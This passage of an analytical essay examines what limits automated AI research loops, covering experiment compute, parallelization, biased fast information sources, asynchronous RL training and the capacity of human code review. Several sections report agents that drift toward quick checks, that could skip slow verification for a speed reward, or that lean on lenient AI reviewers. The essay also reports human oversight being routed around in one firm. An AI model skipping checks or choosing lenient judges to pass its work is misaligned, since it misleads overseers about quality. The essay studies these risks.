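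An AI could skip an experiment if it could predict the result. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Einstein's theory of general relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit before anyone tested the theory on new data. Current models are far worse at prediction. Jaffe and Sherburn asked them to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, and the best models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess's error and the smallest error that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030.

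Experiments can also come to need less compute. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson argues that the number of experiments can grow even on fixed hardware, because doubling the efficiency of the algorithms lets the same chips run twice as many. These gains can be large. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026.

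A sceptic could reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models are useful, and those take more compute as the models grow. Davidson answers that algorithms improved no more slowly over the past decade, even though the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. His answer works only if small training runs predict large ones well enough.

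The three months it takes to train a model could shrink too. Eth and Davidson suggest that if training became 30 times as efficient, a laboratory could cut a two-month training run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model. Faster progress would then shorten the delay that limits growth in Burtsev's model. Davidson and Houlden tried a version of their model in which some progress goes towards shorter training runs, and their main conclusions stayed the same.

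A loop can sometimes avoid waiting for a test by building something that works whatever the result. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers gave GPS satellites two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. Somebody still has to find out which clock is right, but the launch doesn't have to wait for the answer, so a blocking channel becomes a non-blocking one. If the questions interact, though, this approach quickly takes more resources. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and a design that allows for all of them may take more resources than running the tests.

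### Limits on working in parallel

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that economic models of AI research have neglected the limits on running experiments in parallel. Many of these models allow for diminishing returns to extra researchers, but still assume that enough researchers could produce any rate of progress. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks this is implausible. No number of engineers joining a robot factory today could double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to identify, build and test improvements over several rounds.

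In his model, the useful amount of research is limited either by the researchers and equipment or by the "parallelization technology" that lets them work together, whichever is scarcer. Examples of this technology include an accurate simulator, which lets engineers test many changes to a factory at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

AI research has limits of both kinds. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips can run more experiments at once but may not make any single experiment finish sooner. A million AI researchers also have to avoid duplicating each other's work and learn from each other's results. This is harder for copies of one model because they tend to share the same biases, but they also start with the same knowledge and can exchange code and results instantly, which makes it easier. Trammell therefore expects a large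 one-off gain when AI replaces human researchers, but still a limit on how many AI researchers can usefully work together.

The outcome depends on how fast that limit rises. If it rises at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual argument for an intelligence explosion still holds. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology as a whole, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell thinks that automating research will probably still cause an explosion, but that we can't predict when from past growth rates.

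### The slow corporations

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine three companies that use the same total computing but have very different amounts of labour and time.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company today | Similar to leading AI companies today | Level of the world's 100 best |
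| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt and Lifland expect SlowCorp, which has much less labour than NormalCorp, to achieve at most about a tenth as much. They argue that if losing so much labour slows progress that much, gaining at least as much should speed it up a lot. They think AutomatedCorp would progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is 20 times.

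Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be crippled but AutomatedCorp would gain little needs to explain why adding labour should matter so much less than removing it. The CES formula offers a possible explanation. With equal weights and ρ at −1, a hundredth of today's labour would make progress about 50 times slower, but 100 times today's labour would not quite double the speed of progress. SlowCorp could therefore be crippled even if AutomatedCorp weren't very fast.

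Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that AI research happens to be at such a turning point. They note that the computing used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without labour or computing becoming the only thing that matters. A commenter replied that the field had time to adapt as the balance changed. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher and no established way of using them, so part of its trouble would come from the sudden change. Its failure would therefore be weaker evidence about AutomatedCorp, which would have decades of thinking time to adapt. The thought experiment is a good test of whether someone's intuitions are consistent, but the tenfold and twentyfold speed-ups are still guesses.

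### Whether labour can replace computing

Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the speed-up of AI research at between about 2 and 100 times. Davidson gives several reasons to expect AI research to be less constrained. The estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas automation would change it by several orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. AI research may also have several routes to progress, such as better data or better programs around existing models, and an explosion needs only one of them to avoid the bottleneck.

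Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, and that a shortage of computing would matter little until labour had grown about 100,000-fold. That threshold looks too high, because with equal weights, 1,000 times the labour speeds up progress only 10-fold if ρ is −0.2, compared with 32-fold if ρ is 0. Although he is a leading defender of the argument, he gives only a 10–40% chance that effective training compute (computing adjusted for better algorithms) would grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

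Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for direct evidence in how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used labour and computing between 2014 and 2024. If the two can easily replace each other, companies should switch heavily to computing when it becomes cheap relative to wages. Whitfill and Wu measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is roughly the percentage rise in computing per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. Labour and computing are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if σ is below 1, which corresponds to a negative ρ in the CES formula.

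They analysed the data in two ways and got opposite answers. When they measured computing by the raw number of calculations, σ was 2.58, which would make it easy to replace computing with labour. When they measured it by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

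The difference comes from the growth of the models. The price of a calculation fell sharply relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing, as they would if it could replace staff. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of one full-scale experiment rose faster than wages. If computing is priced per experiment, companies were spending a growing share on something that was becoming more expensive relative to wages, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

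The data are too weak to show which answer is right. They include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and some of the wage figures are estimates from sources such as job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu also lacked figures for research computing in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-scale experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate based on those experiments could be badly wrong.

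Whitfill and Wu consider a software intelligence explosion plausible if labour and computing are substitutes. If these inputs are complements, an explosion would happen only if each improvement in algorithms made the next proportional improvement easier to find. In that case, human researchers could cause an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible.

### Experiments that could settle it

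Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently. Researchers would measure how much progress each group made in a fixed time and find the group size beyond which extra agents mostly duplicated work or got in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast that size can rise, which determines the outcome in his model.

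A larger group may slow down because its members duplicate each other's work or because it has already found the easy improvements, and the experiment has to separate these two causes. Comparing how long each group takes to reach the same score would help, since every group would then have solved an equally hard problem. NanoGPT is close to a best case for a fast loop because it is small enough to retrain quickly. If extra agents soon stopped helping even there, the case for a software explosion would be much weaker. If they kept helping, it would still be unclear whether they could speed up research that depends on large training runs.

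Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly allocating computing to research teams. The same experiment would work with groups of agents, if the number of agents stayed constant. If groups with a tenth of the computing found nearly as many improvements, and those improvements also worked in larger models, a shortage of experiments would be a weak limit. The experiment would test the substitution that Whitfill and Wu tried to infer from company spending.

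It would also help to know how much past software progress came from better training data. Researchers could train old model designs on new data and new designs on old data, then compare the results. AI companies buy much of their data from human experts, so if better data produced most of the progress, a loop that ran on software alone would lose one of its main sources of improvement.

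## The view that loops turn to fast, less accurate sources

The third view is that a loop can come to depend on fast but less accurate channels without anyone deciding that it should, whereas the first two views assume that a loop uses whichever channels its work requires. This could happen because the rule for choosing between sources undervalues accuracy, or because training reinforces whatever behaviour gets its results back soonest. People also switch to faster channels on purpose, as Lopopolo's team did when it passed most code review to other agents, but a deliberate choice is easier to notice and reverse.

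### When the fast source is the better choice

Relying mostly on a fast source is often sensible. Researchers looking for a better material can usually test a candidate in several ways, from a rough computer simulation to a careful laboratory measurement. Multi-fidelity optimisation methods divide a budget between such tests. A statistical model combines the results so far and estimates how much each possible next test would reveal about the quantity that matters. *A General Framework for Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) divides that estimate by the test's cost to find the cheap tests that give the most information for the money.

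If a simulation costs $1 and a laboratory measurement costs $1,000, the simulation gives more information per dollar whenever it reveals more than a thousandth as much. *Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimisation of Syngas Fermentation Simulators* (2023) says it is logical to rely mostly on a much cheaper source that performs about as well, but also raises the concern that cheap tests will crowd out accurate ones. Whether the cheap source really saves money depends on how informative it is and how much it costs. Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues (2024) varied both factors in their tests for *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research*.

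A small example shows what bias does to this choice. Suppose a loop needs to estimate one number. A fast source supplies 10,000 readings a day, but they are too high by 0.5 on average. A slow source supplies one reading a day and has no bias. The random error in a single reading has a variance of 1 for both sources. The expected squared error of an average of n readings is

squared error = bias² + variance/n

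More readings shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged.

| Day | Squared error, fast source | Squared error, slow source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2501 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25005 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.250025 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.25001 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.250001 | 0.01 |

The slow source matches the fast one on day four, when it has produced four readings and the fast source has produced 40,000. A loop should therefore use the fast source if it needs an answer within three days, and the slow one if it can wait longer.

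Often the best plan is to use both sources. Suppose the loop is studying 1,000 compounds and the fast source overrates all of them by 0.5. After 100 days, it has 1,000 fast readings of each compound and slow readings of 100 of them. The average gap between the fast and slow readings gives a good estimate of the bias, and subtracting it cuts the squared error for every compound from about 0.25 to about 0.01. The slow source alone would have left 900 compounds unmeasured. But this correction only works if the bias is the same for every compound. If the fast source overrates one family of compounds, as the chemist did in the earlier example, the loop needs slow readings from that family too.

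### When nobody knows the bias

The rule fails when the loop treats a biased source as unbiased. After one day of fast readings, the loop would calculate its squared error as 0.0001, when the true figure is 0.2501. By the same calculation, another day of fast readings would halve the error, while one slow reading would reduce it by about one part in 10,000. The loop would therefore keep taking fast readings, and its calculated error would shrink while its estimate stayed wrong. It would never collect the slow readings that could expose the mistake.

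*Multi-Fidelity Cost-Aware Bayesian Optimization* (Zanjani Foumani, Shishehbor and colleagues, 2022) describes the same failure in engineering design. In its example, a cheap source costs 1 per sample and an accurate one costs 1,000. The two sources give the problem a similar general shape but have different best solutions. A method that divides a sample's estimated value by its cost uses the cheap source so heavily that it can settle on that source's best solution instead of the true one.

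Users of these methods have tried to prevent this by misstating the sources' costs. Zanjani Foumani and colleagues mention entering costs of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 for three sources that really cost 1,000, 50 and 1. This reduces the largest cost ratio from 1,000 to 10, so the method uses the accurate source more. They say such adjustments are laborious and still lead either to a wrong solution or to higher costs than using the accurate source alone.

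Their own method uses fast, less accurate sources only to explore and the accurate source only to home in on the best solution. It also compares the sources on initial data, leaves out any whose results differ widely, and takes its final answer only from accurate samples. They report large improvements over earlier methods on mathematical and engineering problems, but don't guarantee that the method will find the best solution.

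*Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources* (2022) warns that unreliable additional sources can make multi-fidelity methods perform worse than methods that use only the main source, and it proposes a safeguard. A review of automated laboratories, *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026), says that repeated tests with a strongly biased source can use up the budget without much improving the result. It recommends switching to the accurate source once further tests with the less accurate one have little expected value.

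This advice depends on a good estimate of that value, which a loop can't make from fast readings alone. Starting with a few slow, accurate readings lets a loop check its fast source against them. Without them, it may never have a reason to use any other source. The early rounds therefore matter a lot, but they are also when people are most tempted to skip slow measurements to get started.

### How training can favour quick results

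A loop can also drift towards quick results when it has only one source. In reinforcement learning, a model tries an action and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2025) studies agents whose actions are programs that build machine-learning models. Some finish in under a second and others can take hours. To keep chips busy, developers often run many programs at once and train on the results as they come in, which is called asynchronous training.

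Let π(x) be the probability that the model picks action x, Δt the time x takes to run, and T the length of the training period. Yang and colleagues estimate the number of samples of x that training collects as

n(x) ≈ π(x)T/Δt

Suppose the model is equally likely to pick a program that takes one second and a program that takes 100 seconds. In 10,000 seconds, training would collect 5,000 samples of the fast program and 50 of the slow one. Each sample changes the model by an amount that depends on the action's advantage, meaning how much better it scored than expected. Even if the slow program had ten times the advantage, its total effect would be only a tenth of the fast program's. This imbalance leads the model to pick the fast program more often, which makes the imbalance larger. Once the model picks the fast program 90% of the time, training would collect 9,000 fast samples and 10 slow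 ones over the same period.

The formula assumes that the machines divide their time between the two programs according to the model's probabilities. This assumption overstates the bias in some systems. If a machine runs each program to the end before picking again, it starts both programs equally often and would complete about 99 of each over 10,000 seconds.

But even in such a system, the fast results arrive first. With 100 machines, training would receive about 100 fast results in the first 99 seconds and no slow ones. If the model updates on those results, it may start picking the fast program more often before any slow program has finished. The bias should therefore be worst at the start of training, or whenever a time limit stops slow programs before they finish.

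Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, on 12 tasks from Kaggle, a data-science competition website. They trained it separately on each task, usually for one to three days. On one text-classification task, the average run time of the model's programs fell sharply, and the model ended up writing programs that ran in less than a second. These programs used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and scored 0.64, which was worse than some slower programs.

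The loss was small in this case. With all of Yang and colleagues' training improvements, the best programs for the task averaged 0.663. A score of 0.64 was about as good as what GPT-4o, a much larger model, achieved after 100 hours of attempts without any training. The experiment is better evidence that the drift happens than that it does much damage.

Their correction multiplies each update by Δt, the time the action took. The number of samples is proportional to 1/Δt, so this cancels the difference in sample counts. In the example, 5,000 samples with a weight of 1 have the same total weight as 50 samples with a weight of 100. They also divide the weights by the average run time in each batch to keep the updates from becoming too large. With this correction, the model found slower but better programs, including some that used gradient boosting, a method that combines many simple models into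 one accurate one.

However, run times still tended to fall as training went on, so the unequal number of samples can't be the whole explanation. Another possible cause is that simple programs are less likely to crash or run out of time. An invalid solution scored about −10, while a valid one generally scored between −1 and 1. Each extra percentage point of failure risk therefore lowered a program's expected score by about 0.1, more than four times the gap between 0.64 and 0.663. Training with these scores would favour a simple, reliable program over a slightly better one that failed more often, regardless of how it weighted run times.

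This experiment supports only part of the third view. Training favoured actions with quick results, but the same test scored fast and slow programs, so the fast ones didn't bring in less accurate information. Favouring quick results leads to less accurate sources only where the quicker check is also less accurate, for example if an agent could choose between testing an idea on 100 examples and testing it on a million.

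The bias also appears in evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions and create new candidates from the better ones. In asynchronous versions, candidates that are quick to evaluate get more chances to produce successors, as Harada (2021) explains in *A Frequency-based Parent Selection for Reducing the Effect of Evaluation Time Bias*. *The Impact of Asynchrony on Parallel Model-Based EAs* (2023) cites earlier work in which evaluation time was related to a shift in the population that selection for quality couldn't explain. The size of the shift depended on the spread of evaluation times and the number of processors. Harada reduced the effect in simulated problems by accounting for how often the search had already used each candidate.

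### Attempts that finish late

Companies that train large models face the same problem on a bigger scale. The model makes many attempts at each task, and a few take far longer than the rest. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Meituan, reports that the longest 1% of answers are more than ten times the median length. According to *Seer* (2025), waiting for the slowest attempts can take up nearly half of the time spent generating answers. Many developers wait anyway because it makes training more stable.

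Some systems start more attempts than they need and discard the unfinished ones once enough have finished. Suppose a system starts 150 attempts at a hard problem and trains on the first 100 to finish. If correct solutions usually finish later than that, the model will be trained on many quick failures and few correct solutions. Hu and colleagues argue that long attempts often contain the most valuable reasoning, so discarding them badly damages training. They promote an alternative in which older versions of the model keep running until they finish the attempts they started. They report that it made training up to 2.12 times as fast as waiting for every attempt, with no loss in how well the model learned. If so, developers can get much of the speed without discarding slow attempts.

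A system can also introduce a bias without discarding anything. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on models from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes attempts that take from seconds to hours. When training uses whichever attempts finish first, short and easy tasks fill the early batches and hard tasks pile up in later ones, which makes training unstable. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar bias at the start of training and warns that the model may learn a false connection between an answer's length and its score. Its developers generate several batches' worth of attempts before the first update so that long ones have time to finish. Both accounts fit the expectation that the bias is worst early on.

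MiniMax's remedy limits how far training can get ahead of the slow attempts. In a queue of 1,000 attempts, training can use any finished attempt within a window of the oldest 300, but it can't use the 301st until it clears attempts from the front of the queue. A wider window keeps the chips busier but allows more bias. *LoongSage* (2026) uses a similar window for the same reason.

Slow attempts can also drop out because parts of them are too old. The model keeps changing while a long attempt runs, so the early part may come from a version that is several updates old. Solar Open 2's training system ignores the parts that are too old and discards the whole attempt if too little remains. This saves many long attempts that a stricter rule would reject, but long attempts are still the most likely to be discarded.

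Asynchronous training is now common. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek uses it for nearly all of its reinforcement learning and interrupts unfinished attempts once it has enough samples. Interrupted attempts can still be used. *DARTS* (2026) describes systems that set slow attempts aside to run together later, or pause them and resume after the update.

These reports show that drift towards quick results can arise unintentionally. They also show that engineers notice it and will give up some speed to reduce it, at least when it makes training visibly worse. The third view is therefore more convincing for losses that don't show up in any score the developers watch.

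### Rewards for finishing sooner

Developers can also build a preference for speed into the training reward. MiniMax rewards agents during training for finishing a task sooner, as well as for good intermediate steps and the final result. MiniMax uses the speed reward to teach agents to do several parts of a task at once. But an agent can also save time by skipping a slow check, and a reward based only on completion time would be the same for both.

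Suppose a successful task earns 1 point, and a slow check raises the chance of success from 90% to 95%. The check is then worth 0.05 points, so training favours skipping it if the speed bonus for doing so is 0.1, but keeping it if the bonus is 0.02. A bonus below 0.05 is therefore safe as long as the final score reflects the errors that the check would have prevented. If the score doesn't reflect them, the check adds no points, and training favours skipping it for even a tiny bonus.

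### AI judges in place of people

Human judgement is one of the slowest sources, so developers have a strong incentive to replace it with a model's. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), for example, describes how developers built 5,758 practice tasks for a machine-learning engineering agent. They trusted hand-picked tasks most but had too few of them, so they generated many more automatically. They ran code to confirm that each generated task worked, had a language model judge whether it was valid, had enough data and was suitably difficult, and kept only the tasks that the model recommended. By relying on the model's judgement, they deliberately gave up some accuracy for much higher bandwidth.

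Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, compared AI judges with human experts. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the main research questions of two unpublished papers. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect when data in tables no longer resemble the data a model expects. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model usage and a separate budget for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference, which the researchers who wrote the original papers then graded.

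The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the experts rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. During the work, each agent could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. This reviewer never accepted a draft and mostly returned a "weak reject", a grade or two milder than the experts' verdicts. It found many of the same faults, but it listed the most serious ones alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all about equal weight.

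If AI reviewers share this leniency, adding more reviewers won't remove it, just as more fast readings couldn't remove the bias of 0.5. Expert grades on a sample of papers could show how large it is, but the sample would have to include good papers. These two papers were both bad, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected anything.

The agents also consulted AI review tools from outside the project. One recommended accepting early drafts while the others were much more critical, and both agents gave the lenient review too much weight. Speed can't explain this, because all the reviewers were fast. A loop that can choose its own reviewers may come to rely on the most lenient ones as well as the fastest.

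### Haste or poor judgement

At first sight, these agents seem to have preferred speed to accuracy. The agent working on personas planned to explore approaches for 42 hours but settled on one after five. The other agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never changed course again, although about 110 hours remained before the original deadline. The agents rejected promising ideas after testing them on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand. They answered reviewers' criticism mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both spent less than half of the $3,000, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection.

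Getting more information per hour or dollar can't justify this behaviour. A smaller test is worth choosing when it saves time or money for something else, but these agents left much of both unused, so they could have run larger tests without giving anything up.

Other evidence points to poor judgement. One agent spent nine hours on a final experiment using three powerful chips, so the agents didn't avoid slow work altogether. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the study of tabular data with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent made nearly the opposite mistake with its money. It spent most of its $3,000 trying out different ideas and had only a few hundred dollars left when it came to write the paper. It used up the full budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining.

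Kirgis and colleagues think the agents have a poor sense of how much they can do in an hour, because they learned from human writing and a person could not revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon as an agent can. The agents may therefore have stopped at about the point where a person would have run out of time. The researchers disagree among themselves about why the agents failed to find better approaches, and suggest causes including a lack of creativity and an inability to let go of early conclusions. The instructions may also have contributed, because they required a paper and gave the agents no option to report failure.

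Poor judgement seems the better explanation, mainly because a preference for speed wouldn't explain such different spending. But the evidence comes from only five runs, two of them pilots, on two papers. The core research team also discloses that some members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. And newer models choose experiments better on Jaffe and Sherburn's narrower tasks, so the weakness may not last.

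The distinction matters because better models might fix poor judgement, while a preference for speed learned in training could persist or grow as training continues. Researchers could test which is at work by letting an agent choose between a small dataset and a large, more reliable one, and varying only how long the large one takes to analyse. An agent that prefers speed would choose the large dataset when both took a minute, but the small one when the large one took a day, even with a week to spare. An agent that can't tell good evidence from bad would make the same choice however long the analysis took.

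## How fast human review is, and what happens when it falls behind

Which of the three views is right depends partly on how slow the slow channels are. Human review is a good channel to measure first, because software companies keep timestamped records of nearly every code change and who checked it. Scientists have also estimated the most information a person can handle.

### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They get the figure by working out how many different things a person could have done in a given time, ignoring differences that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist hits each key.

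Their main example is an expert typist copying English text at 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, so each keystroke might seem to convey 5 or 6 bits. But English is so predictable that each letter adds only about 1 bit to what a reader could already guess. With 5 characters in a word, the typist's rate is

2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits a second

Slow fingers don't explain the low figure, because rates are also low when people only have to memorise. Before solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, a competitor must memorise which of about 2^65 arrangements it is in. One record holder took about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. The world record for memorising binary digits works out at about 5 bits a second. Zheng and Meister put reading higher, at 28 to 45 bits a second, so a reviewer may take in information several times as fast as a typist produces it.

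The estimate counts the information a person handles during a task but not what they already knew. Suppose a reviewer studies a design for one minute and writes, "This will fail if two customers edit the same file." By the typist's formula, the warning contains about 50 bits, and the reviewer read at most 2,700 bits to produce it. But they may have recognised the fault only because they had watched similar systems break for ten years. At 10 bits a second and 2,000 working hours a year, ten years add up to 720 million bits. *There Are Conscious and Unconscious Agendas in the Brain* makes the related point that the brain's strength lies in parallel processing and background knowledge, not speed.

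Bits also measure how far an answer narrows the possibilities, regardless of what is at stake. A "no" conveys at most one bit, whether it prevents a spelling mistake or a year of wasted work. The 10-bit figure therefore roughly indicates how much AI output people can inspect, but not how useful their inspection is.

### Reading and writing speeds

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. According to the website Education Progress, most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, and the limit is about 800 even under favourable laboratory conditions.

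For comparison, the August 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes 78.1 tokens a second, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*. A token is a word or part of a word. If a token averages three quarters of an English word, the model's speed is

78.1 × 60 × 0.75 ≈ 3,500 words a minute

It would take about 15 average readers, reading around the clock, to keep up with one such model, and about 15,000 to keep up with a thousand agents. If the readers worked 40 hours a week while the agents ran all the time, the thousand agents would need about 62,000 readers.

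A thousand agents is a realistic number. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, on a stage of AI adoption in which hundreds to thousands of agents run and people step in only for exceptions. He says Anthropic is pushing toward that stage.

The comparison exaggerates the amount of reading. Agents spend part of their time waiting for tools, and much of what they write is reasoning or discarded drafts. If 1% of their words ended up in finished work, the thousand agents would need about 620 full-time readers. But finding a subtle fault in a program takes longer than reading prose of the same length.

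Reviewers also have other work to do. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of developers at a large multinational software company, in which the median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. In eight hours, the middle of that range, an average reader can read about 114,000 words, which the DeepSeek model can write in 33 minutes.

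### How a review queue grows

If the number of changes arriving each day, λ, is larger than the number reviewers can check, μ, the backlog grows by λ − μ every day. A team that can check 100 changes a day but receives 150 will have 1,500 waiting after 30 days, and a change submitted then will wait 15 days for review.

Delays start to grow before the team reaches its limit, because changes arrive irregularly and some take longer to check than others. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time from submission to the end of the review is

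W = 1/(μ − λ)

If reviewers can handle 100 changes in an eight-hour working day (μ = 100), the average wait is about 10 minutes when 50 changes arrive a day, 48 minutes when 90 arrive and a full working day when 99 arrive. The 10% increase from 90 to 99 changes makes the wait ten times as long.

A team that can't hire more reviewers or slow its agents has three options. It can let the backlog grow, which makes human review a blocking channel that holds back the loop, as in the first view. It can spend less time on each change, which raises μ. Or it can send some changes to a faster reviewer or to none at all, which lowers λ. The second and third options let the loop continue but reduce what it learns from people.

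### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one company through all three. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

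The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, and the median pull request had grown from 35 to 61 lines. The number of human reviewers grew much more slowly.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
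| Developers acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a substantive human review | about 39% | about 21% |

A review counts as substantive if a person wrote a comment. The share of pull requests that a person approved without comment stayed at about 50%.

People reviewed a smaller share of pull requests, but they reviewed more in total. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 a year later. The number that people reviewed rose from about 89 to 211, and the number with a written comment rose from about 39 to 65. The number that no colleague had reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11 to 99.

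The comments matter most for the loop's bandwidth, because a 20-word comment contains about 100 bits by the typist's formula, while a silent approval conveys at most one. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and handled most of the extra load by approving about twice as many without comment.

He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by routing work around human review, using AI reviewers and automatic approval, rather than by reviewing faster. They measured the time from a developer's first saved work on a change to its merging, and tracked the 90th percentile, which the slowest tenth of changes exceeded. Across all changes, it rose during 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours and fell again in early 2026. For pull requests with a substantive human review, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with about 63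 before the surge. The overall figure improved because fewer changes went through this slower kind of review.

This weakens the case for treating human review as a firm limit on a loop's speed. Bodkin and colleagues quote a report in which Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. Review did become a bottleneck at this company for some months, and then the company took much of its work out of the queue. A company can drop a rule that a person must read every change, so review is not a fixed limit in the way that the growth rate of cells is.

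### What the flat revert rate shows

Thinner review should let more faults through if the missing comments were useful. He et al. looked for signs of this in reverts, pull requests that undo earlier ones, but reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. They also checked how often developers had to repair AI-authored changes soon after merging them. In the following week, these developers were about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository, but also about 5 points more likely to open a new feature. They seem to have been more active in general, rather than just doing more repairs.

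Human reviewers may have caught little that tests and AI reviewers would have missed. Even before the surge, people approved half of all pull requests without comment, so many reviews may have been a formality. If so, the company lost little by switching to a faster channel, and the second view is right about this kind of work.

But reverts capture only some kinds of fault. A fault leads to a revert only if somebody notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. This is less likely when fewer people read the code and an agent can write a repair in minutes. Design faults that make a product harder to change may also take years to appear, and the data end about five months after November 2025, when AI-authored code began its steepest rise. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but He and colleagues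 can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

Even a serious loss might barely move the revert rate. The share of pull requests with a substantive human review fell by 18 percentage points. Suppose that a comment would have prevented a serious fault in one in 50 of those, and that developers reverted half of the faulty changes. The revert rate would then rise by

0.18 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0018

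or 0.18 percentage points. That would be hard to spot in monthly figures, although it would mean 360 serious faults in every 100,000 pull requests.

The flat revert rate is therefore good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is all He and colleagues claim, but weak evidence that the missing human comments were worthless. A company could test whether such comments matter by choosing pull requests at random for a thorough human review, then comparing their failures and repairs over the next two years with those of changes that only an AI reviewed.

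The study has other limits. It covers one firm, which didn't cap spending on AI tools and had many new repositories, so He and colleagues think its productivity gains are closer to an upper bound than to an average. Developers also chose when to start using AI. Estimates of the average effect on a developer's output range from 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method. The figures on review coverage have no comparison group, so they may also reflect other changes in company policy.

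### What reviewers report

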